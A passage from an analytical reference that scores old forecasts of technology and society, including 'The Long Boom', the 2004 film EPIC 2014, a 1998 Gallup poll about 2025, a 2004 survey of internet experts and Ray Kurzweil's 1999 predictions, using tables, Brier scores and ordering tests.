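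The order score depends on what counts as electronic cash. Excluding home voting, seven of the events happened clearly enough to date. They make 20 pairs, because the history gives videophones and animal organs the same year. If electronic cash arrived with Apple's phone payments in 2014, 13 pairs (65%) are in the forecast order, and a random ordering does at least that well about 23% of the time. If it arrived with PayPal's early growth, around 2000, 16 pairs (80%) are in order, and a random ordering does at least that well about 5% of the time. Both scores are better than the average for a random ordering, but they depend partly on the budget and welfare claims, which were close to existing trends.

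"The Long Boom" was least accurate about technology's effects on society. It predicted that the gains would spread to everyone, and that American politics would welcome immigrants and become more generous. It also predicted that Britain would join the euro. British and American shares did rise for ten years from March 2009, but Dunn attributes this to cheap money from central banks, while British productivity growth fell and wages stagnated. Smartphones let platforms such as Uber pay people by the task, and about 4.5 million British workers now do platform work at least once a week.

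"The Long Boom" got some social changes right. It predicted that American crime would fall, which it did for most of the next two decades, and that people would shop for groceries online. But most of its political predictions assumed that the new technology would make politics more cooperative, which did not happen.

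## EPIC 2014, a 2004 film about the future of news

In November 2004 two young American journalists, Robin Sloan and Matt Thompson, released an eight-minute online film called *EPIC 2014*. Its narrator looks back from a fictional Museum of Media History in 2014 and explains how Google and Amazon joined forces and pushed the press aside. Like "The Long Boom", it presents the future as a dated history. Almost none of its events happened as told, yet people who rewatch it often call it prescient.

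Sloan and Thompson, who made the film, described its origins in Poynter (2005), the website of the journalism school where both had worked. Early in 2004 they began to wonder what news would be like if software assembled each story from a database of facts to suit the reader. They presented the idea to journalists in slides, but most were interested without being moved, because they were confident that their own products would always be more credible. A colleague suggested jolting the next audience, so Sloan and Thompson presented the idea as if it had already happened. They dropped most of the technical detail and added companies, mergers and a court case. After each showing, they asked the editors what they would do that day to avoid being sidelined.

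The film was therefore closer to a planning scenario than to a forecast. Thompson joked on Snarkmarket, the pair's blog, that "this exact future will never come to pass". The poor grades for the details are weak evidence of what the two believed, but they still show how much a viewer could have relied on the story. About a million people had seen it by July 2005.

### The chain of events

The first half of the film recounts real history. Personalize Media's *So this is the future heh*, a 2005 blog post, transcribes most of the fictional second half. In that half, Google buys TiVo, a maker of television recorders, and Microsoft responds by buying Friendster, an early social network. Google then merges its services into the Google Grid, where anyone can store or publish anything. Microsoft launches Newsbotster, which ranks news by what a user's friends are reading.

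In 2008 Google and Amazon form Googlezon. In 2010 it defeats Microsoft with software that writes a separate news story for each user, using sentences and facts taken from every source. The New York Times sues over copyright in 2011 and loses in the Supreme Court that August. In March 2014 Googlezon launches EPIC, the Evolving Personalized Information Construct, which gives everyone a custom package of news and pays contributors according to their popularity. The Times leaves the web and becomes "a print-only newsletter for the elite and the elderly".

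The grades below were made for this reference using Arb's correctness scale, and the outcomes are based mostly on general knowledge. Google's actions alone count as Googlezon's. The first score is lenient because it includes anything that happened by the end of 2014, even if it happened later than predicted. The last score doesn't depend on which company was involved.

| Event | Year in film | What happened | As told, by 2014 | As told, by late 2026 | Any company, by late 2026 |
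|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google buys TiVo | About 2005 | Rovi, a TV-guide company, bought it in 2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft buys Friendster | 2005 | News Corporation bought MySpace, a rival network, in 2005 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Google Grid offers almost limitless storage | 2006 | Google Drive, 2012, with limits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft ranks news by friends' reading | 2007 | Facebook did, by about 2009 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
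| Sony's e-paper is cheaper than paper | 2007 | Still about $700 in 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google and Amazon merge | 2008 | They became rivals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computers write a news story for each user | 2010 | Chatbots do so on request, since 2023 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The Times sues over copyright | 2011 | It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The Supreme Court rules against the Times | 2011 | No such ruling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
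| Everyone gets a custom news package | 2014 | Several companies' feeds, none covering all media | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Contributors earn a share of advertising | 2014 | Google's YouTube, from 2007 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The Times goes offline | 2014 | It grew online | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The film's predicted events score 4 of 24 points (17%) by 2014 and 5 (21%) by late 2026. Ignoring company names raises the second score to 12 (50%), so wrong company names account for 7 of the 19 lost points. Only one event came fully true as described, the sharing of advertising money with contributors, and it is among the least quoted.

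The film's most obvious miss is its prediction about the Times. The paper had 13.76 million subscribers after the third quarter of 2026 (Owen 2026, *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*), and 13.2 million of them were digital-only (Abu-Fadel 2026, *New York Times adds 420,000 digital subscribers in third quarter*).

The film's court case has proved more accurate. In it, the Times objects to "fact-stripping robots". In a radio interview with On the Media about a year after the release, Thompson imagined Googlezon arguing that it treats the newspaper as reporters treat their sources, taking information they freely provide and compiling it into a report. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In its September 2026 motion, OpenAI argued that copyright law does not protect reported facts, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle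 heats up* (2026). This is close to the defence Thompson imagined, although OpenAI also relies on fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

But the film's case reaches the Supreme Court within a year of being filed. The real one was still waiting for a trial judge's ruling almost three years after it was filed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Predicting some kind of lawsuit was also fairly easy. The news agency Agence France-Presse sued Google over Google News in March 2005, four months after the film came out.

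### Why the companies were wrong

Sloan and Thompson built their future from companies that were well known in 2004. Thompson told On the Media that Google stood for search, Amazon for recommendations and Friendster for social networking. They chose TiVo partly because of a statistic that almost everyone who tried it was won over. Thompson admitted that the name "Googlezon" spurred them to merge Google and Amazon as much as anything else did.

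When the film came out, the companies that later dominated social news were tiny or did not exist. Facebook was nine months old and open only to students at some American universities. YouTube started in 2005 and Twitter in 2006. A forecaster could not have named the last two, and had little reason to pick Facebook over a dozen similar sites. The best available forecast, though hard to dramatize in a film, was that some unknown company would win.

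Picking winners was still hard seven years after the film came out. In 2011 John Battelle, a journalist who helped found *Wired*, graded the film on his site, Battelle Media, and said that the start-ups Facebook, Twitter and Tumblr now owned social news. Yahoo bought Tumblr for $1.1 billion in 2013, and a later owner sold it for a small fraction of that in 2019. Battelle also ruled out the established companies too quickly, because Google had bought YouTube in 2006. The film's makers correctly predicted that Google would become one of the most powerful companies in media, but it did not do so by joining with Amazon, as they had expected.

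### Two verdicts on the broad claims

Battelle found that the film got the broad trends right but that "the timeline and the details" were "utterly wrong". He said it correctly predicted cloud computing, social news and people who build an audience by choosing things for others to read. Verdicts from 2014 were similar. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, pointed out that Google and Amazon had become competitors, but thought the makers had foreseen both the benefits and the dangers of personalised media.

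Sources and Methods' *EPIC 2014* (2019), a blog essay, calls the film in some ways the worst set of predictions ever made, but also one of the best long-range forecasts its author had seen. It praises a passage near the end of the film, in which EPIC gives the savviest readers a deeper and broader summary of the world than ever before, but is for too many people "merely a collection of trivia, much of it untrue". The essay argues that most people today would agree with this description if "EPIC" were replaced with "internet".

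The essay therefore warns against applying research on forecasting too freely to forecasts like Sloan and Thompson's. That research mostly studies yes-or-no questions, such as whether Google and Amazon will merge by a certain date. What the media will look like in ten years is a more important question, but no single event settles it, and Sloan and Thompson seem to have answered it by some process other than adding up small predictions.

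This argument has some merit. An editor in 2004 had more use for the film's theme than for the name of TiVo's next owner. The theme also held up even though the predicted events did not happen. In the film, personalised news depends on a merger that combines Google's technology with Amazon's recommendations, but it arrived without one. This suggests that the makers believed in the outcome first and invented the plot to explain it.

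The praised passage is much weaker evidence of foresight, though. Replacing "EPIC" with "internet" removes its boldest claim, that one company's system would filter everything. The rest covers most possible outcomes, because it says the new media would be excellent for some people and terrible for others. The only remaining claim specific enough to be wrong is that EPIC's commercial success "preempted any discussions of media and democracy", and it is wrong. The discussions may have come late, but politicians, academics and journalists have argued about social media and democracy for years.

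### Could the broad claims have failed?

The next table shows what would have counted as failure for six themes of the film, with 2014 as the deadline. The scores are again this reference's own.

| Broad claim | Already visible in 2004 | It would have failed if | Correct | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep files and media online | Gmail's free gigabyte of storage | Most people still kept them only at home | 2 | 2 |
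| Software chooses news for each reader | Amazon's recommendations | Few people used personalised feeds | 2 | 3 |
| The public makes much of the news | Blogs | Professionals still did most of the reporting | 1 | 2 |
| Much of it is shallow or untrue | Tabloids, chain e-mails | Hard to say | 2 | 1 |
| One company controls what people see | Google's lead in search | Several companies shared the audience | 1 | 3 |
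| Old news organisations hardly matter | Falling newspaper sales | Leading papers kept their influence | 1 | 3 |

The broad claims score 9 of 12 points (75%), compared with 17% for the events by the same date. Five of the six could have proved false, and three of those were partly wrong: professionals still did most of the reporting, a few large companies shared the audience, and the leading papers survived while many smaller ones shrank or closed. Broad forecasts can therefore be scored, and the essay is wrong if it means that they cannot. But the grader has to supply the thresholds that the forecaster left out, and a generous grader can choose easy ones.

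None of the six predictions rates above 3 for difficulty. A reader of Battelle Media commented that people had predicted something like the Google Grid since the 1960s, under the name "utility computing". Sloan and Thompson didn't claim to see far ahead, and wrote in Poynter that 2014 would not resemble the film "Because 2005 already does". Thompson said he already got his news from feeds he had chosen on a site called Bloglines. But he told On the Media that news ranked by what friends were reading did not yet exist anywhere, so personalised news rates a 3.

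Difficulty also depends on whose expectations count. The editors at Poynter's seminars thought the idea improbable, so they would have rated most of the predictions in the table a 4 for difficulty. Bloggers complained that the film was behind the times. In 2004, internet experts also answered survey questions about 2014, so the film's predictions can be compared with informed opinion.

Gary Hayes, who wrote the post on Personalize Media, made a rival forecast at the time. Like the film, he expected media to become personalised, but he thought that many companies would take part and that very little would die. He expected big companies to become "conduits and not controllers". Hayes was right about the number of companies and about newspapers and television, which mostly changed rather than died. He was wrong about control, and the film was more accurate, since the ranking software of a few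 companies determines much of what people see.

An even duller forecast would have been more accurate than both. It would have said that by 2014 more people would get news online, that software would choose some of it, that much of it would be poor, and that the leading newspapers would still exist. Anyone could have made this forecast by extending the trends of 2004, and every part of it would have been correct. But it would not have spread to a million people, and editors might have ignored it, as they had ignored the slides.

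### The four tests

Seven of the film's twelve predicted events had happened at least partly by late 2026, or four if the company involved has to match the one in the film. Of the seven, only the computer-written stories and the lawsuit happened after 2014.

The film's dates were too early for some developments and too late for others, so no single correction would have fixed them. News Corporation bought MySpace in the year the film gives for Microsoft's purchase of Friendster. YouTube began paying contributors three years after the film instead of ten, a pace multiplier of 3.3. Other developments were slower than predicted, with multipliers of about 0.6 for news ranked by friends, 0.4 for the lawsuit, 0.3 for computer-written stories and 0.25 for the Google Grid.

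Six events have dates clear enough to put in order, again ignoring which companies were involved: the purchase of a social network, online storage, friend-ranked news, computer-written stories, the lawsuit and payments to contributors. Ten of the 15 pairs (67%) happened in the order the film forecast, and a random ordering does at least that well about 23% of the time. One of the ten required no foresight, because the Times could not have sued over computer-written stories before they existed.

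The film's predictions about the effects on readers were mostly right. Digital by Default's *Remembering Googlezon (EPIC 2014)*, written in the month when the film is set, says the film anticipated the privacy problems that companies like Google would create and the poor quality of much of what people post. It adds that print news declined slowly, whereas the film showed it dying quickly. The film's freelance editors, who sell their skill at filtering the news, resemble today's newsletter writers and influencers.

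Another reader of Battelle's site argued that the film's forecast about newspapers failed because the film worked as a warning. Rupert Murdoch, who then ran News Corporation, did watch it, and told American newspaper editors in 2005 that owners like him had to overhaul their internet strategies. But the Times already had a digital division in 2004, and a speech by that division's chief executive had started Sloan and Thompson talking.

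## What the public expected of 2025 and internet experts of 2014

Whether a story like *EPIC 2014* showed foresight depends partly on what other people expected at the time. Two surveys recorded such expectations. In 1998 Gallup and USA Today asked ordinary Americans about life in 2025, and in 2004 researchers at Elon University and the Pew Internet & American Life Project asked internet experts about 2014. The respondents answered separate questions, so their answers are not narrative forecasts. But the answers show which predictions were common at the time, which graders of old forecasts usually have to guess.

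### The 1998 poll

Gallup interviewed 1,055 Americans by landline telephone on 30 September and 1 October 1998. *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*, by Evans and Saad of Gallup, reports that 56% expected online shopping to replace physical stores by 2025 and 52% expected widespread remote work. Fewer expected mass transport largely to replace cars (38%) or ordinary Americans to travel in space (29%). Evans and Saad paraphrase most of the questions, and other accounts give more exact wording for some. KGUN 9's *Throwback Poll*, a local news report, describes the shopping question as being about "most stores", and CNN (2025) quotes the longevity question as "people will routinely live to be 100 years old".

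Ten of the items had clear outcomes by the end of 2025. The table treats the share of people who expected each event as a probability and gives the squared error that goes into the Brier score.

| Event by 2025 | Expected it | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Black president | 69% | Yes | 0.10 |
| A woman president | 66% | No | 0.44 |
| People routinely live to 100 | 61% | No | 0.37 |
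| A cure for AIDS | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A cure for cancer | 59% | No | 0.35 |
| Ordinary Americans travel in space | 29% | No | 0.08 |
| Mass transport largely replaces cars | 38% | No | 0.14 |
| Most people are self-employed | 34% | No | 0.12 |
| A deadly new disease | 76% | Yes | 0.06 |
| Contact with aliens | 26% | No | 0.07 |

The majority was right on six of the ten. The squared errors add up to about 2.08, so the Brier score is 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But only two of the events happened, so saying "no" to everything with complete certainty would have scored 0.20, and giving every event a 10% chance would have scored 0.17.

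These comparisons depend on which items the grader includes. KGUN 9 reports that 74% expected gay marriage to be commonplace, which came true, and Newser's *Here's What Americans in 1998 Got Right About 2025* (2026) reports that 60% thought human cloning would not be commonplace. Adding both items lowers the public's score to 0.19 and raises the score for always saying "no" to 0.25. News summaries of the poll also contain mistakes. Newser lists "most people would be self-employed" among the accurate predictions and says 65% expected it, but Evans and Saad give 34%. The 65% is probably the share who said it would not happen.

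### Why a share of people is not a probability

The score of 0.21 makes the respondents look more accurate than they were, because a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how sure anyone was. The share who said yes shows only how many thought an event more likely than not. If every respondent had thought there was a 60% chance of a Black president, the share would have been 100%, and if they had all thought the chance was 40%, it would have been zero.

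The respondents did worse individually than the poll did as a whole. If a yes counts as 100% and a no as 0%, a respondent's Brier score is the proportion of their answers that were wrong. The average respondent was right on about 57% of these ten items, counting no opinion as a no, and so scored 0.43. The poll did better because people disagreed, and treating the share who said yes as a probability makes disagreement look like caution. Averaging opinions is a sensible way to forecast, but the average can come out near 50% even if no respondent in 1998 was cautious.

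### Online shopping and remote work

The majority was wrong about shops. E-commerce made up 0.6% of American retail sales in late 1999, when the U.S. Census Bureau series begins, between 16.0% and 16.7% in each quarter of 2025, and 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026). The public was right that online shopping would grow, but about five dollars in every six were still spent through other channels.

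The online share of sales rose by 0.8 percentage points between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate it would take another 41 years to reach half, around 2067, which is 69 years after the poll instead of the predicted 27. The pace multiplier would be about 0.39. This projection is crude, and shops could close faster than sales move online. KGUN 9 says the growth of e-commerce "broadly" matches the prediction, but that is true only if "replace" means "compete with".

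Remote work is harder to grade because "widespread" has no obvious threshold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 22.4% of people at work in 2025 teleworked in the survey week, and 10.5% did so for all their hours. Telework made up 15.5% of all hours worked. A different official survey produced a higher figure because it covered full-time workers and counted any work done at home that day. Allwork.Space's *More Americans Worked From Home In 2025, Despite Return-To-Office Push* (2026) reports that 34.9% of these full-time workers worked from home for at least part of an average day.

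The prediction was wrong if "widespread" means most workers, but right if it means common. It deserves a 1 on Arb's correctness scale. Telework rates also differ sharply between jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *52.5 percent of workers in financial activities teleworked in June 2026* (2026), only 3.9% of workers in accommodation and food services teleworked that month, compared with 52.5% in financial activities. An expert in the 2004 survey had foreseen this limit, pointing out that "nobody is going to make cappuccinos in Starbucks from home".

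Adding both items to the previous twelve, and counting both as wrong, raises the public's Brier score to 0.21. On that count, the public's expectations were about as accurate as assuming that nothing would change, since always saying "no" also scores 0.21.

The majority view of remote work in the 1998 poll looks more accurate now than it did in 2019, when someone grading it would probably have marked it wrong. GWI's *Prediction vs reality* (2025), a consumer-research company's review of old predictions about 2025, found that many forecasters expected more home working but none before 2020 expected a pandemic to cause it. The pandemic does not seem to explain the whole change. Gallup found that the share of American workers who had ever telecommuted rose from 9% in 1995 to 42% in 2019, before the pandemic, and reached 49% in 2020. But because a single day at home counts as having "ever" telecommuted,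 these figures understate how much the pandemic increased regular home working.

### The 2004 survey of internet experts

*The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) describes a survey that ran from 20 September to 1 November 2004, ending just before *EPIC 2014* came out. The researchers emailed just under 1,000 technology experts and social analysts and asked them to pass the invitation on, so some respondents were simply interested members of the public. About half of the 1,286 responses came from people who had been online before 1993. The sample was not random, so it can't show what internet experts in general believed.

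Respondents read 14 statements about the next ten years and could agree, disagree or challenge the wording. The researchers wrote the statements "to inspire reactions" and did not necessarily believe them. According to Elon University, they put several ideas into each statement to encourage discussion.

The next table shortens the statements. The grades use Arb's correctness scale but are this reference's own, based mostly on general knowledge. Shares are percentages of all respondents, including the 15 to 20% who skipped each question.

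| Statement about 2014 | Agreed | What had happened by 2014 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A devastating attack hits the information network or the power grid | 66% | Costly attacks, but none on that scale | 0 |
| Connected devices allow more surveillance and lead to more arrests | 59% | Phone data became routine evidence | 2 |
| Most students spend part of the school day in virtual classes | 57% | A minority did | 0 |
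| Telework and home-schooling blur work and leisure and change family life | 56% | Phones did more to blur them | 1 |
| Independent creative work circulates freely and draws wide attention | 54% | It did, notably on YouTube | 2 |
| All media stream online, and computers displace the television | 53% | Streaming spread, but television stayed | 1 |
| 90% of Americans have much faster internet at home | 52% | Roughly 70% had broadband | 0 |
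| Most users can easily copy files through anonymous networks | 50% | Possible, but few did so anonymously | 1 |
| Groups of zealots grow as they organise online | 48% | They organised online, but total numbers are unclear | 1 |
| Civic involvement rises substantially | 42% | No clear rise | 0 |
| Online medicine eases high costs, mistakes and poor access | 39% | Costs kept rising | 0 |
| Social networks grow and increase trust | 39% | They grew, but trust did not | 1 |
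| Most people filter out opposing views, and politics polarises | 32% | Politics polarised, but most people still met opposing views | 1 |
| Security is solved, most votes are cast online and turnout rises | 32% | None of the three | 0 |

The statements score 10 of 28 points (36%). This score grades the people who wrote them. The respondents deserve credit only for agreeing with the right statements, which they did slightly more often than not. The seven statements with the most agreement score 6 of 14 points, and the other seven score 4.

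The statement that drew the most agreement, about a devastating attack, was one of the clearest misses, but respondents interpreted it differently. Simson Garfinkel, a computer-security writer, said there was already "roughly one devastating attack every 6-12 months", so by his reading the statement was true before the survey. He asked whether the researchers meant an attack with loss of life. Another respondent, a science writer, thought the network was too decentralised for an attack to take it down for a day.

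Nobody publishes a count of arrests that depend on connected devices, and some respondents objected that the surveillance prediction was unmeasurable. Police use of phone records had grown so much by 2014 that an increase in such arrests is hard to doubt, though the evidence came from phones far more than from clothes or appliances. One respondent wrongly expected radio tags to become the familiar example. Almost nobody knew the abbreviation RFID in 2004, but the respondent wrote, "In five years, everyone will." Ball and colleagues made the same mistake two years later when they put the tags all over the Joneses' Britain.

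About half of the respondents rejected the statement on online voting, and they were right. The expert who proposed a revision was less accurate, predicting that most votes would move online even though security concerns would remain and turnout would not change.

### Statements that were nearly stories

Many of the 14 statements were short narrative forecasts in which a technology spreads and changes society. One respondent complained that the statements usually described a chain of three events, each causing the next, and asked how to answer if only the first two seemed likely.

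The statement about social networks predicted that people's networks would grow and that trust would grow with them. Many respondents agreed with the first half but doubted the second, because they expected the internet to bring fraud and rumours too. Only 39% agreed with the whole statement, while 27% challenged it, the highest share for any of the 14 statements. By 2014 the first half had come true and the second had not. In Elon University's *The Trust Train* (2017), another canvassing of experts, the future of online trust was still "hotly in dispute". The percentages for the whole statement don't show that respondents who doubted only the second half were right about both.

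Some written answers were more precise than the tallies. James Brancheau, a media analyst, wrote that television would remain central to most households and that the tipping point would come "closer to 2020". Another respondent thought telework would take two decades, not one, to change family life. Both now look well judged, but a reader with hindsight can find good predictions among hundreds of comments, just as admirers found the right paragraph in "The Long Boom". Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking standard, predicted that the internet would replace schools and reverse the movement of people to cities.

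### How the two groups compare

Eight of the 2004 statements have clear grades of 0 or 2, and two of those eight came true. If we treat the share of people who agreed with each statement as its predicted probability, the experts' Brier score on these eight is 0.23, close to the public's 0.21. Leaving out people who skipped a question raises the experts' score to 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Excluding them is fairer, because skipping a question is not the same as saying no. Since this choice changes the score so much, a small difference between the groups would mean little.

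GWI ranks the respondents to the 1998 poll among the best predictors of 2025 that it found, and groups of experts and chief executives among the worst. This ranking is weak evidence because GWI publishes no scores and the lists it compared covered different subjects, but it agrees with Wise's finding that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy.

The two surveys differed too much for a fair comparison of their accuracy. The public looked 27 years ahead and answered mostly simple questions, while the experts looked ten years ahead and answered compound ones. A compound prediction is less likely to come true, and a longer deadline gives an event more time to happen. Gallup also sampled the general public, while the 2004 survey was open to the experts' friends.

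Remote work is the only adoption question the two groups nearly shared. The 56% of experts who agreed that telework would expand enough to change family life by 2014 were too early. In Gallup's surveys, the share of workers who had ever telecommuted rose only from 32% in 2006 to 37% in 2015. The public had a similar expectation for 2025, and the pandemic came before that deadline. It also moved most students into virtual classes in 2020, six years after the experts' deadline. Most of the experts who answered the question on home internet accepted a figure of 90%, despite having far more relevant knowledge than the public. MediaShift (2014) reports that only 71% of American adults went online at all on a typical day that year.

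The surveys provide little information about timing beyond this, because the researchers chose the deadlines and respondents could only say whether something would happen before them. A Black president, for example, took office 16 years before the deadline, but the poll didn't record whether respondents expected that early or late. Since each survey asked about a single year, we also can't test whether respondents predicted the order of events correctly.

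The public and the experts worried about different social effects. Nearly 80% of the public expected less personal privacy by 2025, and a majority of the experts expected more surveillance. Both were right on this question, which the earlier surveillance stories also raised. But 57% of the public expected the crime rate to get worse, when it was in fact lower in 2025 than in 1998. The experts were slow to expect harm to politics, and half disagreed with or challenged the statement about filtering and polarisation. By 2014 they had become less hopeful. According to PBS, that year's Elon and Pew survey was the first in which most respondents described as many potential harms as benefits.

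### What a storyteller has to beat

A correct prediction deserves credit only to the extent that it went beyond what people already expected. The "plague" in *Wired*'s 1997 list of spoilers impressed readers in 2021, but a year after the article came out, 76% of Americans expected a deadly new disease by 2025. The article's forecast that gene therapy for cancer would be perfected by 2012 was bolder on timing, though 59% of the public expected some cure for cancer by 2025. Its claim that Americans would vote electronically from home by 2008 looks worse by the same standard, since even in 2004 only 32% of the internet experts thought most votes would be cast online by 2014.

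*EPIC 2014* does better on this test. The experts expected the internet to change news and publishing more than any other institution, rating the change 8.46 on a scale where 10 meant radical change, so the film's general theme was already common opinion among them. But only 32% agreed that most people would use the internet to filter out opposing views, so the film went further than most experts would have by predicting news tailored to each reader, with poor results for many.

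Newspapers could also turn the survey into a story. The Raleigh News & Observer's *Experts anticipate attack on Internet* invited readers to "Zoom ahead to 2014", when clothes and refrigerators would report on their owners, and built its story around the shares of experts who agreed with the survey's statements. Readers had no way to tell that the researchers had written those statements to provoke a reaction.

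A storyteller in 1998 could have beaten the public most easily by predicting less change. Four hopeful answers, about a woman president, long lives and cures for AIDS and cancer, account for 73% of the public's squared error on the ten items. GWI reaches a similar conclusion from its own review. The most successful forecaster it found was Thomas Harper, a scientist and blogger, and many of his correct predictions were that things would stay the same.

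## Ray Kurzweil's 1999 portraits of 2009 and 2019

Few forecasters have predicted more change than Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on reading machines for blind people and dictation software. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described daily life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in the present tense. After each portrait he imagines talking with a woman living in that year, who tells him about her family and, in 2019 and 2029, about her virtual assistant George. Kurzweil used the same method for all three years, so the book is a good test of how accuracy changes as predictions reach further ahead.

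### Computing power that had to double every ten months

Kurzweil calls his method the law of accelerating returns. It holds that the computing power a dollar can buy grows exponentially, and that the growth rate itself rises. In the portrait of 2009, a $1,000 computer does about a trillion calculations a second. In 2019, a $4,000 computer does 20 million billion, which is Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. (Both prices are in 1999 dollars.) Power per dollar therefore has to grow 5,000-fold in ten years:

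log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 doublings in 120 months, or one every 9.8 months.

The portrait of 2029 assumes about the same rate. Kurzweil's later figures imply a much slower one. In a recent talk, transcribed in LifeArchitect.ai's *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that computation for the same price has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 18 months.

Kurzweil's forecast of a trillion calculations a second by 2009 came true, at least by the peak speeds that manufacturers advertise. Luu calls the claim "technically true" but considers peak speed a silly measure. Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 was far off. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares it with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion calculations a second, about 1/1,800 of the predicted speed. Luu, who followed the chip industry's plans in the late 1990s,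 recalls that engineers already expected that period's faster growth to be temporary.

### What the volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised the best-known gradings of the book. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) he split the portrait of 2009 into 172 statements, which volunteers rated as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine of the 18 people who signed up did some grading, giving 531 verdicts in total. According to his notes on method, Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but no benefit of the doubt on vague wording. Graders had to consider whether someone who believed a statement in 1999 could have profited from it. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, graded the same statements separately.

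*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (Armstrong, 2020) split Kurzweil's portrait of 2019 into 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned a total of 3,078 verdicts, and 24 of them graded every statement. One grader was Kokotajlo, who published his own forecast a year later.

| Share of verdicts | 2009, nine volunteers | 2009, Youtopia | 2019, 34 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% (12% each) |
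| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| Weakly false or false | 46% | 57% | 65% (15% and 50%) |

Kurzweil did much worse at 20 years than at ten, but the comparison exaggerates the decline. In 2020, Armstrong told graders to judge each statement as of 2019, with no extra time. A grace period proportional to the one allowed for the 2009 predictions would have run until 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Armstrong also told graders to exclude the effects of Covid, which moved most meetings and classes online a few months after the end of 2019, the year for which Kurzweil had predicted that change.

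Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the verdicts on each statement, scoring true as 1 and false as 5. The standard deviation would be 0 if all graders agreed, about 1.4 if their verdicts were spread evenly across the scale, and 2 if half said true and half false. The average was 0.97. Graders disagreed most, at 1.7, about whether computation is so widespread that a student's lack of a computer "is rarely an issue". They agreed completely on only five statements, which they marked false. All five describe lifelike virtual presence or touch, so they may reflect only one or two mistakes by Kurzweil. More than 46% of graders chose "cannot decide" on the claim that people now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, which one reader called a blindingly obvious fact.

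### Scores from 7% to 86%

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct" (he expected them to come true within a year or two), 17 partially correct and three wrong. He gives his accuracy as 86%, counting the first two groups as accurate. In an earlier count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had divided his predictions into 108 and put 102 of them, or 94%, in those two groups.

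Luu's 7% is 4 correct predictions out of 59. He used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which includes some from other books, so his score and Kurzweil's cover different sets of predictions. Luu also found that the correct predictions tended to be dull, such as the predictions that the world economy would not collapse and that deaf people would use cochlear implants, which were already in use in 1999.

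Luu rejects Armstrong's percentages as well. Volunteers could skip statements, so he considers the totals meaningless and prefers to average the verdicts on each statement. By that method, only 3 of the 105 statements about 2019 round to "true". His objection has some force for the 2009 grading, where one volunteer supplied about a third of the verdicts, but it is weak for 2019, because the volunteers gave 86% of the possible verdicts. Averaging also pulls scores towards the middle, so only 32 statements (30%) round to "false", although half of all verdicts were "false".

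Armstrong's volunteers graded every statement in the chapter and gave Kurzweil about half the score he gave himself. Kurzweil objects that critics pick out his few errors and ignore the rest, which is true of some critics but not of these volunteers. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) found the predictions surprisingly good and the self-assessment very inaccurate.

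### Why graders disagree about single statements

Kurzweil wrote of 2009 that "Cables are disappearing." He marks this correct because wireless connections were spreading and he had not said the cables would be gone. Luu marks it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. The sentence can describe either a trend or its result, and a trend is much easier to predict.

Kurzweil wrote that computer displays built into eyeglasses "are also used" in 2009. He marks this correct because the US Army and a few companies had them. Luu points out that pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999, so limited use can't count as a successful forecast. Armstrong's profit rule supports Luu, since an investor who expected a consumer market by 2009 would have lost money.

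Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. In 2010 he got near that number by counting the devices on a person's desk, and he predicted that chips with several processors would soon raise the total. A reader of Armstrong's post replied that a chip with several processors is still one computer.

His forecast about telephones that translate speech is harder to defend. Kurzweil wrote that in 2009 people would commonly use them for many pairs of languages, and his evidence that this had come true was a handful of phone apps released that year. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review of the book, had said that the translating telephone would "be perfected" within ten years. A reader in 1999 evidently expected much more than those apps could do.

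### Eight statements about 2019, regraded

The 2020 grading came before large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, reached the public. The grades below are this reference's own, on Arb's scales, and rest mostly on general knowledge. The delay is the number of years from 2019 until the statement became clearly true.

| Statement about 2019 | By late 2026 | Correct in 2019 | Correct by late 2026 | Delay | Difficulty |
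|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality speech translation is routinely available | Phones translate live calls | 1 | 2 | 5 years | 3 |
| Assistants come with a choice of personalities | Chatbots do | 1 | 2 | 4 years | 3 |
| People begin to have relationships with automated companions | Millions use them | 1 | 2 | 3 years | 4 |
| Many reports of computers passing for human, which experts dispute | True by 2023, since overtaken | 1 | 2 | 4 years | 3 |
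| Speech and gestures largely replace keyboards | People still type, even to chatbots | 0 | 0 | Over 7 years | 3 |
| Nearly all transactions involve a simulated person | Uncommon | 0 | 0 | Over 7 years | 4 |
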